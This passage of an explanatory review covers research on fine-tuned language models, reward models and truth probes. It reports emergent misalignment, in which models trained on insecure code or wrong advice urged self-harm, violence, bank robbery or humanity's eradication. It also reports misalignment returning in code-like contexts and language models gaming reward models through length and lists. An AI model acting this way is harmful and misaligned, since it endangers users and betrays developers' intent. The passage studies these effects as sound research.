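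The remedy requires a simple way to recognise danger and a safe action to take. A speed limit is easy to check, and a train can usually stop. It is much harder to check whether a network has missed a person on the track, because an independent checking system would also have to detect people. Zeller and colleagues write that conventional automation alone is not enough for driverless trains on open track, where people and objects can get in the way, so they expect to use machine learning for obstacle detection.

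## Fine-tuned language models, reward models and probes, 2022–2026

Users can send a language model almost any text, but developers adapt large models with small data sets. A few thousand example answers can change how a model responds to every other request, and a limited set of human comparisons determines how a reward model scores texts that nobody has compared. Researchers use a few hundred labelled sentences to look for a direction in a model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones. In each case, pretraining on huge collections of text makes some solutions much easier to reach than others. This can make the outcome more repeatable, but the easy solution may not be the one the developer wanted.

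### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity.

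*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate was 20% on eight questions the team had picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports no such effect from training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational material. The educational control suggests that insecure code alone does not cause the effect and that the apparent purpose of the answer also matters.

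Fine-tuning trained the model's choice of the next token only in contexts that began with a request for code. The model could fit the 6,000 examples equally well by writing insecure code and otherwise answering as before, or by giving harmful answers to everyone.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each kind, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set with three random seeds. Every set of wrong advice caused broad misalignment, as measured on 44 test questions, and the correct advice did not. A model fine-tuned only on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money. Subtly wrong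 answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

### Why a general solution is easier to reach

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and co-authors studied the effect with cleaner data sets, such as risky financial advice. They produced it even with a rank-1 adapter, a very small correction to a network's weights. In later work, Soligo and co-authors compared a generally misaligned solution with a narrow one confined to the training topic. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the general solution was much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability.

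A linear example shows how this can happen. Suppose each request has two features, one that is always 3 and one that is 1 for coding requests and 0 for all others. Fine-tuning has to raise a harmfulness score, w·x, by 10 on coding requests, so 3w₁ + w₂ = 10. The weights (3, 1) do this with a length of about 3.2, but they also raise the score of every other request by 9. The weights (0, 10) leave other requests unchanged but have length 10. Gradient descent from zero only adds multiples of (3, 1), so it reaches the general solution, (3, 1).

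The general solution in this example is also more stable. Changing each weight vector by 10% of its length in the worst direction lowers the score on coding requests by 1 for the general solution and by 3.2 for the narrow one. Both results depend on the shared feature having the larger value. If the values for coding requests were 1 and 3 instead, the shortest solution would be (1, 3), and the score on other requests would rise by only 1.

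Pretraining may be why a shared feature is so prominent. Wang and colleagues looked for one with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on wrong advice, then kept the ten that best controlled misalignment. The strongest represented what they call a toxic persona. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activity caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity suppressed the misalignment.

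In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with published weights. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web pages from a pretraining dataset for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

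These experiments show that the features can control the behaviour, but they are weaker evidence about why fine-tuning strengthens those features. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the persona account may be more a correlation than a mechanism. They also tested whether a different path through training would end at a narrower solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, varying how the step size rose and fell, and looked for a run that was better aligned than another despite an equal or lower training loss. The differences were small and shrank as the number of test questions grew. The test covered only one model and one data set, so another method may still find a narrow solution.

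### Differences between models and seeds

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, separately on secure and insecure code, using two seeds for each model. They tested the models on 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 completed this sentence with the end of a friendship after fine-tuning on secure code, and with a threat at gunpoint after fine-tuning on insecure code. Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment.

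The table lists the models with a significant effect for at least one seed. The numbers are the average scores after secure code minus those after insecure code.

| Model | Weights | One seed | Other seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
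| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that only two of the 12 models are consistently affected. This count exaggerates some differences, because the 0.99 for Llama was not statistically significant while the 1.02 for Qwen3-235B was. Still, the effect on Llama roughly doubled when only the seed changed, and seven models showed no significant effect with either seed.

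Larger models tended to be more misaligned. The correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67 with GPT-4o included, though its size is an outside estimate. Models above 200 billion weights accounted for most of this correlation. An earlier study by Thomas Dickson and co-authors, which covered models of 1 to 32 billion weights, had found a weak trend in the opposite direction.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test items on the topic of the training data. Models with nearly identical overall rates of bad behaviour had very different rates of the individual behaviours, much as the 100 versions of BERT with similar test scores differed on changed sentences. The study used only one seed for each combination of model and data set, so some of the differences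 between models may be differences between runs.

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved each model several times during training. In five of the seven runs with significant misalignment, they found an earlier version that had learned at least 90% of the coding task and showed no significant misalignment. The linear example does not predict this, because its two scores rise in proportion from the first step. The example could still fit the result if harmful answers appear only after a larger rise in score than insecure code requires. A non-significant result on 720 completions also does not prove that a model has no misalignment.

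Stopping training early worked less well for models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, and no run could keep 90% of its performance on the medical task without misalignment. This test is weaker evidence of how far the behaviour spreads, because bad medical advice overlaps with the questions about harm and safety.

### Ruling out the general solution

Developers can add examples of good answers to ordinary questions, which rules out solutions that are harmful everywhere. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, 200 such examples fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that recovery also seemed almost immediate at first in its experiments, but this apparent speed depended on surface properties of the data. After the researchers evened out these properties while preserving the meaning, the models went through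 repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

In the linear example, only the narrow solution, (0, 10), leaves ordinary requests unchanged. But the model's output still rises by 5 for a request that merely resembles code and has a value of 0.5 on the coding feature. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar effect in language models. Several common remedies removed most misalignment on standard questions, but the models became broadly misaligned again in contexts that resembled the unsafe training data. A good score on ordinary questions could therefore mean either that the behaviour is gone or that the test contains nothing to trigger it.

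A more general remedy is to penalise every departure from the original model. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tested a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's token probabilities have moved from the old ones. A model trained with this penalty could still learn to simplify algebra when the operators had their usual meanings, but it failed to learn three further tiers of the task. The penalty did slightly improve the result on questions in Faroese. Because it favours solutions close to the original model, it helps only if the behaviour the developer wants is also close to the original model's.

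### Reward models classify pairs of answers

A reward model gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers, where a person has marked the better one. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers y₂ to y₁ is

σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the function that logistic regression uses. Training a reward model is therefore two-class classification. The discriminant is the difference between two scores, and its sign predicts which answer a person will prefer. If the score is a weighted sum of features, w·φ(x, y), the difference is w·(φ(x, y₂) − φ(x, y₁)). Each pair then becomes a single point, and the boundary is a hyperplane through the origin.

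Any feature that depends only on the prompt cancels in the subtraction. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change any predicted preference. This doesn't matter when one reward model compares answers to the same prompt, but it makes the median or minimum of several reward models' scores meaningless. They therefore added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

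Features of the answers themselves cause more trouble. Suppose that in every training pair the preferred answer is better by 1 on accuracy, while the difference in length lies anywhere between −1 and 1. Two reward models, with weights (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) for accuracy and length, both classify every pair correctly. If a language model then learns to produce answers that are worse by 1 on accuracy but longer by 5, the first reward model lowers their score by 1 and the second raises it by 1.5. Training a language model against the second will therefore push it towards the answers on which the two reward models disagree.

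### Reward models that share a pretraining run

Eisenstein and colleagues, including Alex D'Amour and Katherine Heller from the work on underspecification, measured such disagreements. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights. The five models of each size differed only in the seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. The team then fine-tuned each model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were to judge summaries of Reddit posts, the helpfulness of replies in a conversation, and whether a summary agrees with its source.

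On ordinary validation data, the 25 models were about equally accurate. At the largest size, their mean accuracy on the Reddit summaries was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The team then used each reward model to pick the best of 16 generated answers. At every size, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different answers more than half the time on the Reddit and conversation tasks. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, since several of the 16 answers could be almost equally good.

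The scores of the chosen answers are harder to dismiss. Each reward model's choices got their highest scores from that model, lower scores from models from the same pretraining run, and the lowest scores from models from other runs. The gap remained at the largest size.

Selection alone can produce this pattern. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 answers then has an average score of about 2.5, but only half of this is quality. A reward model with unrelated errors would score the same answer at about 1.25 on average. If half the variance of the error comes from a shared pretraining run, another model from that run would score it at about 1.9 on average. About a third of that score is error the two models share, so their agreement overstates the answer's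 quality.

Yuntao Bai and co-authors had seen a milder form of this in 2022. They trained two reward models on separate halves of their preference data, then trained a language model against one and scored it with the other. The two reward models' scores diverged as the language model moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that this test understated the problem, because both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data. In their experiments with reinforcement learning, the reward models agreed less and less about the answers during training, especially when the penalty for departing from the original language model was weak.

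Combining five reward models helped. On the Reddit summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected answer higher than an ordinary one 85.3% of the time when a single reward model was used for selection, 87.3% with ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and 90% with ensembles that varied the pretraining seed. Later methods, such as averaging weights, build reward ensembles with less computing, but Eisenstein and colleagues note that these vary only the fine-tuning.

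Even the more varied ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. Training against an ensemble doubled the length of the Reddit summaries. In the conversation task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data, but about 50% of the model's answers after training. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Thomas Coste and co-authors had reached a more favourable conclusion about ensembles using preference labels generated by a program.

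Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles usually give good warnings near the decision boundary but poor ones far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. In the length example, if every member gave length a weight of 0.5, they would all score the longer, less accurate answers higher.

### Probes for truth

A linear probe is a linear classifier whose inputs are a network's activations, the numbers that one of its layers computes for a text. Researchers use probes to find out what information a layer contains. For example, they feed true and false statements to a language model and fit a hyperplane that separates the activations for the true statements from those for the false ones. The hyperplane's weight vector is a candidate "truth direction".

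A good fit on the training statements is weak evidence that a probe has found a direction related to truth. For example, a layer may have 4,096 activations and a probe may be trained on 500 statements. If the statements' activation vectors are linearly independent, Cover's count implies that a hyperplane could separate them under any labelling. The probe's weights could then change in at least 3,596 perpendicular directions without affecting any training score, as with the covered pixel in the camera example. Held-out statements on the same topic are a better test, but only statements of other kinds can show whether the direction relates to truth in general.

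Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argued for such a direction in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They trained probes on one set of statements, tested them on others, and found that the probes generalised better in larger models. One of their methods used the direction from the mean activation of the false statements to that of the true ones, which is Fisher's rule without its correction for spread. In larger models this did about as well as the alternatives. They also trained probes to recognise likely text instead of true statements. These did worse than chance on some data sets where likely statements tended to be false, so the truth probes were detecting more than plausibility.

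Telltale wording in true statements would be a simpler explanation for why the probes carried over, but it does not fit the evidence. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tried to predict truth from short word sequences alone, without a language model, and the result was close to chance on most of the data sets.

Negation has been the main difficulty. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reviews earlier work in which probes failed on negated statements even when trained on some. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple facts were almost perfect on such facts from the fourth layer on. In layers 4 to 10, however, the same probes ranked negated statements nearly in reverse, scoring false ones above true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

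Two features are enough to produce this reversal. Suppose t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Suppose also that a is 1 if the things the statement mentions belong together, as Paris and France do, and −1 otherwise. For "Paris is in France" and other statements without "not", a equals t. A probe with weight p on t and weight q on a gives these statements a score of (p + q)t, so any weights with a positive sum separate the training data. For negated statements, a equals −t and the score is (p − q)t, so the labels reverse whenever q is larger than p. If an early layer represents only whether things belong together, p is effectively zero, and no probe at that layer can classify both kinds of statement correctly.

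*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that whether a probe succeeds on negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. However, its test for success is lenient, because a probe passes if it ranks a true statement above a false one more than half the time.

The results for larger models and middle layers make it plausible that language models represent something close to truth, at least for simple facts. But *Truth-value judgment in language models* also finds that truth directions depend on the surrounding context, and warns that a probe may pick up a related property, such as what people commonly believe. Uncontroversial facts can't separate common belief from truth, however many are used, because the two have the same labels on all of them.

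### Predicting a model's rule from its internals

A model's internal structure might show which rule it has learned when test scores cannot. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted all the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equally many opening and closing parentheses. Under the nesting rule, closing parentheses must also never outnumber opening ones as we read from left to right. The string "())(" is valid only under the counting rule.

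The million training strings included none with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but improper nesting, although such strings are common among all possible strings. Of the 20-symbol strings with equal numbers of both, only one in 11 is properly nested. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary validation data, but on the omitted strings some followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A small third group classified the omitted strings only by whether the first symbol was an opening parenthesis, although these networks did not use that shortcut on ordinary strings.

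One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, while two- and three-layer networks could learn either the nesting rule or the counting rule, depending on the seed and the settings. A penalty on large weights favoured the nesting rule with two layers and the counting rule with three. Every one-layer network trained with the penalty followed the counting rule, and the first-symbol shortcut appeared only without the penalty. The simplest rule for a network therefore seems to depend on its design.

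Li and colleagues then examined the networks' attention heads, components that give each position in the input a weight. Using only ordinary strings, they looked for heads whose weights separated the positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones from all other positions. Networks with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the omitted strings. The team repeated the experiment with 79 networks that turn English statements into questions, where two grammatical rules fitted the training data. Again, an attention pattern on ordinary sentences predicted which rule a network would use on new ones.

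The heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When the team forced every head to weight all earlier positions equally, networks with one type of head followed the nesting rule less often, as expected. Networks with another type followed it more often, which means that their original attention pattern had reduced the rule-following it predicted. The same intervention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ordinary and omitted strings were only weakly correlated. An engineer who disabled a component and tested the network only on ordinary inputs could wrongly conclude that the component did not matter.

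To make this kind of prediction, researchers need many networks that have learned different rules, and they need to know which rules are possible. They usually have neither for a large language model. Li and colleagues also expect the analysis to be harder at scale, because larger models depend less on any single attention head and vary less from run to run, though some random variation remains. If nearly all runs learn the same rule, researchers have few examples of the other rule from which to identify its internal pattern.
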